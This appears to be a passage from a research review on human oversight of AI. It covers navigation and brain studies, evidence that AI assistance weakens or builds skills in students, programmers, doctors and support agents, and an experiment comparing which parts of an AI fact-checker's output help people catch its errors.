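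Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, compared people's brain activity when they were finding their way with their brain activity when they were following instructions. They recruited 24 young adults who hardly knew Soho, a dense area of central London, and excluded anyone who rated their sense of direction as poor. Participants had a week to study a pack on the area's 26 streets and 23 possible destinations, then spent two hours walking around Soho with an experimenter who tested and corrected them.

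The next day, they lay in a scanner and watched ten films of walks through Soho, none of which repeated a route from the tour. The scanner measured blood oxygen, which rises and falls with brain activity.

In five of the films, participants had to navigate. They saw a photograph of a destination, indicated whether it was to their left or right, and, before each junction, chose the best way to go. They chose correctly about 80% of the time. In the other five films, the researchers asked them not to navigate, and the screen showed them which button to press. All the films followed a fixed route, whichever button people pressed. The researchers varied which films each person had to navigate, so differences between the streets should not explain the results.

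They wanted to know whether the brain keeps track of the streets open to a traveller. For each stretch of street between two junctions, they calculated its degree centrality, which is the number of other stretches connected to it. Suppose a woman is walking along a street with a crossroads behind her and a T-junction ahead. Three other streets meet hers at the crossroads and two meet it at the T-junction, so its degree centrality is 3 + 2 = 5. She could turn either way at the T-junction:

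- The street on the left is a dead end. It connects to two other streets at the T-junction and none at the far end, so its degree centrality is 2, a fall of 3.
- The street on the right also connects to two others at the T-junction, and it meets four more at its far end. Its degree centrality is 6, a rise of 1.

For the main analysis, the researchers recorded only whether the number rose, fell or stayed the same.

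When participants were navigating, activity at the back of the right hippocampus tended to be higher when they entered a street with more connections than the last one, and lower when they entered one with fewer. For the films with instructions, Javadi and colleagues found no significant relationship. They also compared the two conditions directly and found a significant difference. This comparison was necessary because a clear result in one condition and an unclear one in the other could still have been due to chance.

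The activity probably reflected participants' memory of the streets, because they could not have just counted the connections on the screen. Eleven other people who didn't know Soho watched the films and could not reliably tell whether the number of connections had risen or fallen, although two people who knew the area very well could. Participants had the same memory available when they followed instructions, but this measure showed no sign that they were using it.

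The films also included forced detours, where the camera did not take the best available street. When participants were navigating, they had to plan again after a detour. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning, was then higher when more paths lay just beyond the next junction. Javadi and colleagues interpret this as a search through the possible routes, one junction at a time. They found no such relationship when participants were following instructions.

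### Why "switched off" is the wrong description

The Soho study's main finding is that activity in the hippocampus did not follow the changes in the streets when people were given instructions, as it did during the other kind of film. The hippocampus could still have been equally active during both. Yet people often sum up the study as showing that a satnav "switches off" the hippocampus, and even Dahmani and Bohbot describe it as having found less hippocampal activity when people followed instructions.

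In another experiment, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 21 people as they learned two virtual mazes, each with 12 landmarks (*Agency Modulation of Hippocampal Activity During Spatial Navigation*). Participants explored one maze freely and saw the other on a guided video tour. Overall hippocampal activity was higher during the tour. But when participants later had to find landmarks themselves, they succeeded more often and took less time in the maze they had explored freely, even though they had passed only about eight of its landmarks, on average, each time they explored it.

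Lin and colleagues suggest that lower activity can be a sign of a better mental map. When a rat first runs along a new path, individual cells in its hippocampus respond to several places. With practice, each cell responds to fewer places, so total activity falls as the map becomes more precise. The human scans could not pick out individual cells, so this explanation is an inference. But the experiment shows that more activity in the hippocampus need not mean someone is learning a place better.

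*Canonical cortico-hippocampal dynamics underlie memory of navigational episodes* supports the same caution, noting that average activity in the hippocampus often doesn't rise above baseline during navigation. In that study, people's spatial memory was related to how their hippocampal activity changed over time, but not to its average level.

Lin and colleagues also found that the right caudate nucleus was more active when people explored freely than when they watched the tour. If guidance simply shifted the work from the hippocampus to the caudate nucleus, we would expect the opposite. A likely reason is that the caudate nucleus also helps people choose actions, and a person on a tour has few to choose. These scans therefore do not confirm the analogy between following directions and forming habits.

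Participants in the Soho study either found their way from memory or followed instructions. The study did not test map reading, so its results can't show whether reading a map is more like navigating or more like following instructions. Following a route line drawn on a map could fall anywhere between the two. The study also did not test learning, because everyone had learned the streets before entering the scanner.

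How recently people learned a place may also matter. *Hippocampal and Retrosplenial Goal Distance Coding After Long-term Consolidation* compared a recently learned place with a highly familiar one. In the new place, activity in the hippocampus tracked the distance to the destination. In the familiar place, activity in another region, the retrosplenial cortex, tracked this distance, and hippocampal activity did so only when the route ahead had many turns. The Soho result may not apply to people travelling through streets they have known for years.

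### Taxi drivers, bus drivers and the Knowledge

The best-known evidence that building a mental map can change the brain comes from London taxi drivers. To get a licence, they must learn roughly 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest within six miles of Charing Cross station. Drivers call this "the Knowledge", and it usually takes three to four years.

*London taxi drivers and bus drivers* (Maguire, Woollett and Spiers, 2006) compared licensed taxi drivers with bus drivers who had similar driving experience and stress levels but followed a limited set of routes. The taxi drivers had more grey matter (the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies) towards the back of the hippocampus and less at the front. Among the taxi drivers, those with more years of experience had more grey matter at the back of the right hippocampus and less at the front. The researchers found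 no such relationship among the bus drivers.

Bus drivers are a useful comparison for taxi drivers because they drive through the same city all day without having to plan a route. But unlike people who follow a satnav, they know their routes by heart and drive them without turn-by-turn directions. The comparison also doesn't rule out that people who already had more grey matter at the back of the hippocampus were more likely to become taxi drivers.

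Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, scanned 79 men who were about to start training as London taxi drivers and 31 who were not training. Three to four years later, they rescanned the comparison group, along with 39 trainees who had qualified and 20 who had not. The three groups had not differed significantly at the start. By the second scan, grey matter at the back of the hippocampus had increased in the trainees who qualified but had not changed significantly in the trainees who failed or in the comparison group.

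This is good evidence that learning a very large map can change an adult's brain. It is weaker evidence about why only some of the trainees changed. Those who qualified had trained for an average of 34.6 hours a week, compared with 16.7 for those who failed, over a similar number of months. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 5,800 hours of training against 2,600. Woollett and Maguire also suggest that the successful trainees may have been genetically predisposed to this kind of change. They tested each group separately, and only 20 of the trainees who failed came back, so they could have missed smaller growth in that group.

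The trainees who failed, like those who qualified, were better than the comparison group at judging how London landmarks relate to each other in space. So people can gain useful knowledge of a city's layout without any brain growth that a scan detects, and testing what they know is a better guide to their mental map than scanning their brain.

Learning the Knowledge may also make some new information harder to remember. After 30 minutes, the newly qualified drivers remembered less of a complicated figure than the comparison group, although the groups had performed alike before the training. An earlier study, *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* (Woollett and Maguire, 2009), compared 20 licensed taxi drivers with 20 other men. The taxi drivers knew London's landmarks better, but they had more trouble learning pairs of words and the positions of 16 objects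 on a board. Their attention, reasoning and ability to recognise single items were similar to those of the other men. The difficulty therefore seems limited to forming certain kinds of new association.

### Hippocampus size in everyone else

Taxi drivers are an extreme case, and hippocampus size does not seem to explain why some ordinary people find their way better than others. Clark, Monk and colleagues (2020), in *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?*, scanned 217 healthy adults aged 20 to 41, excluding taxi drivers, pilots and regular orienteers. Participants watched films of two overlapping routes through an Irish town four times, then had to recognise scenes, judge which landmarks were closest together, put photographs of the route in order and sketch a map.

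Their scores varied widely, but Clark and colleagues found no convincing link between those scores and the volume of the hippocampus. They looked at the front and back of the hippocampus separately, at men and women separately, and at the best and worst performers. The only positive sign for navigation was a tiny cluster at the edge of the hippocampus, which was part of a larger area centred outside the hippocampus.

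An earlier study of 90 people had also found no link. Several others did find one, but most studies in this field had only 20 to 30 participants, and findings from such small groups often fail to hold up in larger ones. Eleanor Maguire, who worked on both the newer study and the taxi driver studies, suggests with her colleagues that measurable changes in the hippocampus may appear only after extreme training. If so, the taxi studies can't be used to argue that a driver who uses a satnav will end up with a smaller hippocampus.

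### Years of following directions

Dahmani and Bohbot looked for lasting effects of GPS use in people's behaviour, not in brain scans. They asked 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, about their GPS use and estimated each driver's lifetime hours of use. They then tested the drivers in two virtual mazes without guidance.

In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as pyramids in the distance. Participants saw the paths in neighbouring pairs and had to learn which path in each pair led to an object. They could learn where that path lay relative to the landmarks, or a rule such as "when I see the pyramids, go left". To tell which of the two each participant had learned, the researchers regrouped the paths, so that a path that had been on the left of its pair might now be on the right. Participants who had learned where the correct path lay could still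 find it, but the rule now led to the wrong path.

Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on the first trial after the change. In the other maze, they noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. The correlations ranged from −0.22 to −0.26, so GPS use accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in scores.

Dahmani and Bohbot also asked how often the drivers relied on GPS in different situations and how dependent on it they felt. Nine of the 33 correlations between the three measures of use and 11 measures of performance were significant. Chance alone would usually produce one or two. But many of the measures overlap, so the nine results are not nine separate pieces of evidence.

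About three years later, 13 of the 50 drivers came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more at map drawing, with a correlation of −0.52. They also did worse on the second trial with the regrouped paths, though not on the first. With only 13 people, one or two unusual scores can change a correlation a lot. Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned the follow-up when they began, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

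Dahmani and Bohbot nevertheless argue that GPS use probably caused the decline. Another possible explanation is that people who are bad at finding their way use GPS more. The researchers reply that the drivers with the most hours of GPS use did not rate their own sense of direction any lower than the other drivers did.

This reply works only if people's self-ratings reflect their ability, and in this study they reflected it poorly. Drivers' self-ratings were not significantly related to their performance in the maze where they drew maps. In the maze with the regrouped paths, drivers who rated themselves highly learned the original pairs faster but did worse after the change. Among the 13 who came back, the estimated correlation between GPS use and change in self-rating was 0.29, but the plausible range, −0.92 to 0.98, was too wide to rule out a strong relationship in either direction.

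*How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) gives more reason to doubt the reply. Its survey of 249 people, mostly students, used the same scale for sense of direction. People who used turn-by-turn directions more often rated their sense of direction clearly worse. Those who felt more dependent on GPS were also more anxious about finding their way and less inclined to explore. Someone who dislikes exploring might both rely on a satnav and pay little attention to landmarks, without the satnav causing the inattention.

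Topete and colleagues also tested 61 of these people directly. Participants followed guided routes through a virtual campus, then pointed to eight buildings and placed them on a blank map. People who felt more dependent on GPS did worse. Performance was less strongly linked to actual use of turn-by-turn directions, and that link could have been due to chance. There was practically no link with looking over a route before setting off. With only 61 people, the study could not establish a difference between these last two links, so it does not show that directions are more harmful than maps.

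The table shows these results alongside those of Morrissey and colleagues, whose survey of older drivers also included tests of orientation and memory. Negative numbers mean heavier users did worse or rated themselves lower.

| Study | Measure of GPS use | Link with tested navigation | Link with self-rated sense of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahmani and Bohbot (50 drivers) | Lifetime hours | Weakly negative on 5 of 11 measures | None found |
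| Dahmani and Bohbot (50 drivers) | Feeling of dependence | Negative on 2 of 11 measures | −0.58 |
| Topete and colleagues (61 people tested, 249 surveyed) | Feeling of dependence | −0.34 | −0.56 |
| Topete and colleagues (61 tested, 249 surveyed) | Turn-by-turn directions | −0.23, not significant | −0.46 |
| Topete and colleagues (61 tested, 249 surveyed) | Looking over the route beforehand | 0.01, not significant | −0.19, not significant |
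| Morrissey and colleagues (895 older drivers) | How often they use it | None found | Negative |

In the largest of these studies, older drivers who used GPS more often did no worse on tests of orientation or memory, although they rated their own orientation as worse. Scores on one memory test did differ according to when people used GPS, but the lowest came from drivers who kept it as a backup in case they forgot a route, not from those who used it even on familiar journeys. Morrissey and colleagues suggest that people turn to GPS because they lack confidence, whatever their actual ability.

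This result doesn't rule out lasting harm, especially for younger people. The drivers were 71 on average, so most had learned to find their way long before GPS became common. Only about one in eight GPS users turned it on for most or all journeys. Topete and colleagues suggest that GPS may do more harm to people who start using it around the time they learn to drive, or earlier.

They also describe a 2019 study by Toru Ishikawa that points towards harm. People who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently and remembered routes less well. The link remained after Ishikawa accounted for their self-rated sense of direction and their ability to rotate shapes in their heads. But the navigation test had only three trials, so its scores were not very reliable.

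All these studies depend on people's own reports of how they use GPS, and none assigned people to use it or go without. Researchers could get much better evidence by asking a large group of new drivers to use turn-by-turn directions for a year and another group to plan their own routes from a map. They would test both groups in an unfamiliar town, without aids, at the start and end of the year. Until someone does this, the claim that GPS causes a lasting decline will rest mostly on weak correlations and a follow-up of 13 drivers.

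### What carries over to overseers

For oversight, the most useful finding from the brain studies is that people can know a place and still not draw on that knowledge when they follow instructions. The participants in Soho had learned the streets thoroughly and could choose the right way about four times in five, but their scans showed signs that they used this knowledge only when they had to choose. An experienced loan officer working through a list of AI verdicts may likewise know enough to question one of them but not draw on that knowledge when she reviews it.

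These experiments support having overseers make decisions more than they support showing them a map. In the films that participants navigated, they chose a direction before seeing where the camera would go, as in a judge-first procedure. In the maze experiment, people also did better after moving around for themselves. Neither experiment tested map-like output.

Most oversight doesn't involve navigation, so the comparison also assumes that the brain handles other kinds of knowledge in a similar way. Some evidence supports this. Lin and colleagues cite studies that found map-like patterns of brain activity when people learned about birds with different neck and leg lengths, or about sequences of objects. Javadi and colleagues expect the planning region they identified to be active in other tasks that involve searching through a tree of choices. But loan applications and code changes are much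 messier than the material in these studies, and no participants had to judge them.

The taxi studies are a reason to be realistic about how much overseers can learn. Only about half of the trainees qualified after years of study, and those who did may have become slightly worse at remembering some new material as a result. Few organisations could ask that of their reviewers. But even the trainees who failed knew London better than the comparison group, which is encouraging for anyone who needs only a working knowledge of a field.

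AI verdicts may still do lasting harm, even though the evidence that satnavs do is weak. Reading scans and reviewing code are professional skills that people build through years of practice, and they may fade differently from a general sense of direction. Employers can learn more by occasionally testing their staff without the AI than by extrapolating from drivers.

None of these studies tested whether people notice when guidance is wrong, although the Soho films came close. In some of the films with instructions, participants saw an instruction to press the button for one street, but the camera then went down another. The researchers did not ask whether anyone had noticed, or whether the new street was a worse route.

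A simple change would turn this into a test of oversight. Researchers could train people on the same streets, show them a destination, and give them instructions that sometimes lead away from it. Half the participants would see each instruction immediately, and the other half would choose a direction before seeing it. Everyone could reject instructions they thought were wrong. The researchers would then count how many bad instructions and how many good ones each group rejected, which wouldn't require a scanner.

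## Whether working with AI weakens people's own skill

An overseer who steps in only when the AI fails gets little practice at stepping in. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) worried about this lack of practice and about operators losing track of what the system is doing. Experienced plant operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. An operator who has spent years watching a computer make the adjustments may have become a beginner again. She also needs more skill than usual, because she has to take over when something has already gone wrong.

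People also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use, such as a school subject they once passed an exam in. Operators learn how a plant works mainly by running it and seeing the results, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

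Bainbridge also questioned whether operators can check the computer at all. A company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to decide whether those decisions are acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, concludes that technology has become faster and more reliable but these problems remain.

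Losing a skill is different from never acquiring it. A radiologist who trained before her hospital bought an AI tool may lose some of her ability to read scans, while a trainee who has always used the tool may never develop it. Researchers have to test skilled people before and after they start using AI to show a loss, and compare beginners who learn with and without AI to show that it prevents learning. Most of the good experiments so far are about beginners.

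### Two AI tutors in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*), gives the most direct comparison of different forms of help. It reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without any help.

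The researchers randomly divided the classes into three groups for the practice period. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another also had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which usually gave the answer when a student asked for it. The third group had a guided tutor, also based on GPT-4, that was instructed to give hints without revealing the whole solution. Teachers had given it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

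The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guided tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than the group that never had AI, while those who had used the guided tutor scored about the same as that group. These percentages are relative to fairly low scores, so the table shows the scores themselves, calculated by adding the estimated effects to the averages of the group without AI.

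| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Answer-giving chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying the chatbot's answers, and the most common message to it was "What is the answer?" The chatbot was wrong about half the time. Its arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to catch, lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did. The reasoning errors did not clearly affect students' answers to the matching exam problems, so there is little sign that the chatbot harmed students by teaching them wrong methods.

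Students did not notice the harm. Those who had used the chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who had used the guided tutor overestimated how well they had done. An organisation therefore can't rely on its staff to report that an AI tool is weakening their skills.

The researchers assigned classes at random, so the experiment is good evidence that the chatbot caused the lower exam scores. It is weaker evidence about why the guided tutor did no harm, because the tutor both gave hints and had the correct solutions, and the experiment did not test these features separately. The students took each exam straight after practising, so the results don't show what they remembered months later. The experiment measured how well students learned school maths, and adults who already know their jobs may respond differently.

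### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested working programmers in a similar way. The 52 participants wrote Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could write the full, correct code if asked.

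Programmers who had used the AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz taken without AI, while the others averaged 67%, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, which programmers have to do when they review an AI's work. Using AI hadn't made the programmers significantly faster on average, because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

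The researchers watched screen recordings of the participants and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
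| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions at first, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. The 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. But participants chose how to use the assistant. Curious or more able programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts, and might have scored well however they used it. The 86% comes from only two people. The table is therefore a good source of ideas for a larger experiment in which researchers tell people how to use the assistant.

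The overall gap between the groups is better evidence, since Shen and Tamkin chose at random who got the AI. But the study covered only one library, Trio, and about an hour of work, and participants had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs had required it. The researchers expect that AI agents, which need less human input than a chat assistant, would have a similar or larger effect.

### Doctors before and after AI

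The best-known evidence that experienced professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

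In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the introduction and in 22.4% (145 of 648) after it. The drop of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

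This matters for oversight because the tool can miss a growth, and the doctor then has to find it without a mark on the screen.

But all four centres introduced AI within three weeks of each other, and the study had no comparison group of centres without AI. Anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient.

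Two other results are reasons for caution. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy hardly changed. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, and unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose it in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to the AI marking growths might search less carefully when it is off, although she could still find them if she tried. Doctors do much of their searching while withdrawing the camera, so data on how long this took would have helped to test the idea, but the researchers did not have it.

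Other experiments suggest that AI can quickly reduce effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved their performance at first, but afterwards they did worse without it and were more likely to give up. People are unlikely to lose their reading skills during an experiment, so at least part of the drop probably came from trying less hard. For an overseer, this could have much the same effect as a loss of skill, since the hardest errors to find often take persistence.

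The evidence of forgetting is clearer over longer periods. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

The colonoscopy results also complicate how researchers measure AI's benefits. After the centres introduced the tool, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with it and 22.4% without it, so it seemed to help. But before the tool arrived, they had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. If using AI lowers people's unaided performance, comparing their AI-assisted performance with their current unaided performance will make the AI look better than it is and understate over-reliance. To avoid this, an organisation needs to measure its staff's performance before it introduces AI, or keep a group that does not use it.

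### Workers who kept what they learned

AI help at work can also teach people. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live customer conversations. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. The least experienced and least skilled agents gained the most, improving in both speed and quality.

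*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that researchers found agents who had used the assistant kept some of their productivity gains during outages. Less experienced agents also seemed to have picked up ways of communicating that stronger colleagues used.

These agents received suggested replies, which are a form of directive help, and still appear to have learned from them, so directive help does not always prevent learning. But the study covered one firm, and Tsipursky points out that outages are weaker evidence of lasting skill than a long randomised test would be. The number of issues an agent resolves in an hour is also weak evidence of whether she would notice a bad suggestion.

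The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the researchers add that top workers followed the AI's recommendations more over time, even though this slightly lowered quality. An organisation would most want these workers as overseers. The researchers also warn that if top workers contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the AI may be worse at solving new problems.

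Other workers have gained from AI without losing a skill or learning much. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training used AI for data science tasks. Their new abilities disappeared when they lost access to the AI, which Wiles and colleagues compared to an exoskeleton.

### Why some help teaches and some does not

These results probably differ partly because some AIs explain the work and others do it for people. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those given maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. The Turkish students could also have asked their chatbot for explanations, but most wanted only the answer. So an AI that can explain its work may not teach people anything unless they have a reason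 to read the explanation.

People also seem to learn more when they still do some of the work. During the Trio tasks, the typical programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Many of these were typing mistakes, but some came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and people had to understand it better to fix them. Programmers who repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code scored lowest on the quiz, perhaps because they didn't have to solve the problems they ran into.

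Customer support agents still had to work when the AI made suggestions. They could adapt a suggested reply, see how the customer reacted and use what they had learned on the next call. Tsipursky thinks this feedback may explain why the agents learned while students who copied answers did not, but notes that neither study tested the idea. The tasks also differed in that agents can reuse a good way to calm an angry customer, while students usually can't use the answer to one maths problem to solve another.

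Keeping people busy doesn't ensure that they learn or pay attention. Programmers who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but did not score noticeably better on the quiz. Bainbridge similarly observed that operators who are made to write down instrument readings to stay alert can copy the numbers without noticing what they are.

She also had doubts about displays that are too easy to read. People remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning, so an operator may learn little about a plant from a display that requires no thought. Map-like output could have the same problem. A page that lays out the evidence on a loan application so clearly that the answer is obvious might help an overseer with that application but teach her almost nothing she can use later. None of these studies compared map-like with directive output over months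 of work, so nobody knows how large this effect is.

### Keeping people in practice

Guided hints have the best evidence of any remedy, though that evidence comes from education. In the Turkish school, hints prevented the harm caused by the chatbot that gave answers, but students learned no more than they would have from a textbook. An AI physics tutor at Harvard seems to have done better. According to KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time*, it revealed one step at a time and encouraged students to try each step before it showed the answer.

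The same method would be hard to use for live oversight. The Turkish tutor could give reliable hints because teachers had already supplied the correct solutions. An overseer reviewing a new scan or new code has no such solution, and if the AI has made a mistake, its hints may lead her to the same mistake. Hints are therefore better suited to training on old cases, where the organisation has since learned the right answer.

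Scheduling time to work without AI follows older advice about automation. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2013 safety alert in which the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot to keep up their flying skills. Both are sensible precautions, but neither is evidence of how much practice people need.

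The Polish study suggests that people may need more unassisted practice than one would expect to keep their skill. After the centres introduced AI, doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, yet their detection rate in those colonoscopies was lower than before. If AI caused the drop, turning it off on some days did not prevent it. One possible reason is that doctors usually don't find out when they miss a growth, so they can't learn from the mistake. Unassisted practice would probably work better on cases with known answers, which let people see what they missed. Judge-first procedures are a partial alternative, because the overseer judges every case unaided and can then compare that judgement with the AI's.

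Practice cases can also include faults that rarely occur in live work. But nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for extreme situations rather than responses to specific faults. She warned against making the computer fail more often in live use to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An organisation that wants its reviewers to practise on planted AI errors should probably use separate exercises and tell reviewers that the errors are planted.

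Regular tests without AI can show whether people's skill is fading, though they do not preserve it by themselves. They are necessary because people judge their own learning poorly and because work done with AI can conceal a lack of skill. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied 10,419 competitive programmers who practised on a website where they could use AI freely. Some went on to enter in-person, supervised contests that ban AI. Yao's findings are consistent with those contests admitting people who use AI to support their practice and excluding those who use it as a substitute. The study is observational, so it does not prove that the way they used AI made the difference.

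Supervision matters in such tests. In early trials of the Trio experiment, 25 to 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by switching to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings.

A short test also can't reliably detect a small decline in one person. A reviewer who is right on 80% of cases in the long run could easily score from about 69% to 91% on a 50-case test by chance. An employer could get a more reliable result by combining a whole team's scores and comparing them with scores from before the team started using AI. The test should include cases that the AI got wrong, since a team may have lost the ability to handle those even if it does well on ordinary cases.

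## Which forms of AI output help people catch the AI's errors

A reviewer who has lost none of her skill can still miss an error because of what the AI shows her. Several experiments have measured this by giving people different kinds of AI help with the same questions and separately scoring the questions the AI got wrong. No kind of help reliably led people to catch more errors than they did alone. The best was quoted evidence without a verdict, with which people caught about as many errors as they did alone and were more accurate where the AI was right.

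### Ten versions of one fact-checker

Jain and colleagues ran the most informative of these experiments, using the AI fact-checker that judged sentences written by Gemini. In a second wave of testing, they divided online workers into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group checked sentences using ordinary web searches. The other nine could also see part of the fact-checker's output above the sentence. They had to catch the fact-checker's own errors, such as a verdict of "accurate" on a false sentence.

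The full output had five parts:

- search results: the AI's search queries and the pages it found, each with a short extract
- evidence: the quotations it had picked out as most relevant, with links
- reasoning: a list of the separate claims in the sentence, with a short argument about each that cited the evidence
- judgements: a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence
- confidence: low, medium or high, with a percentage

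A program checked that the quotations matched the search extracts word for word, so the AI could choose misleading evidence but could not invent it. One group saw only the search results, and another also saw the evidence. Six groups saw other combinations of the parts. The last group saw a "debate", in which the AI argued in one full output that the sentence was accurate and in another that it was not.

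The table gives people's accuracy on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was right on about 169 of them and wrong on about 111. Figures marked "about" are estimates based on the overall accuracies and statistical models that Jain and colleagues report.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
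| Search results | about 71% | about 64% | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Overall judgement and confidence | about 77% | about 53% | about 68% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence | 84% | about 47% | about 69% |
| Debate | about 69% | about 59% | 64.9% |

At these rates, a person working alone would catch about 68 of the 111 errors, and a person with the evidence would catch about 71, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A person who saw the same evidence along with the AI's reasoning and judgements would catch only about 50, and the drop from 68 to 50 is too large to be due to chance.

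People who saw the overall judgement with a confidence score also caught significantly fewer errors than unaided people. The groups that saw a judgement alone, or reasoning without a judgement, caught somewhat fewer, but those differences could be due to chance. Showing reasoning without a judgement is therefore not clearly safe. An argument about whether the evidence supports a claim usually makes the AI's conclusion obvious, even when the AI doesn't state it.

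Warnings did not prevent the problem. The researchers told everyone who had help that the fact-checker was still learning and could make mistakes, and the display repeated the warning and labelled each verdict as possibly incorrect.

A bonus for accuracy did not solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered some additional groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. With this offer, unaided people's accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong was 67.1%, up from 61.4% without it. But people who saw the evidence, reasoning and judgements still did much worse on those sentences than unaided people offered the same bonus, and the gap was no smaller than before.

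Every form of help, even a verdict, made people slower than working alone. People with only the search results took longest, perhaps because they had the most to read.

### Why quoted evidence did better

The search results alone made almost no difference, although they included the pages that the quotations came from. The AI's selection therefore seems to have been the useful part. It gave people a few relevant sentences to start from instead of a long list of extracts, and left the conclusion to them.

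When the AI's verdict is wrong, its evidence can still be right, as in the wind-turbine example, or it can be quoted from a misleading source and mislead people. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, not by whether its evidence was sound, so the 64.0% averages over both situations. People may do considerably worse when the evidence itself is misleading.

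In a follow-up with 264 people, the researchers collected more ratings per sentence from people who had the evidence. The majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time. Combining those votes with the AI's answers for the remaining sentences gave 91.3% accuracy over the whole set, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. Some of this gain probably came from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

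### Debate as a form of help

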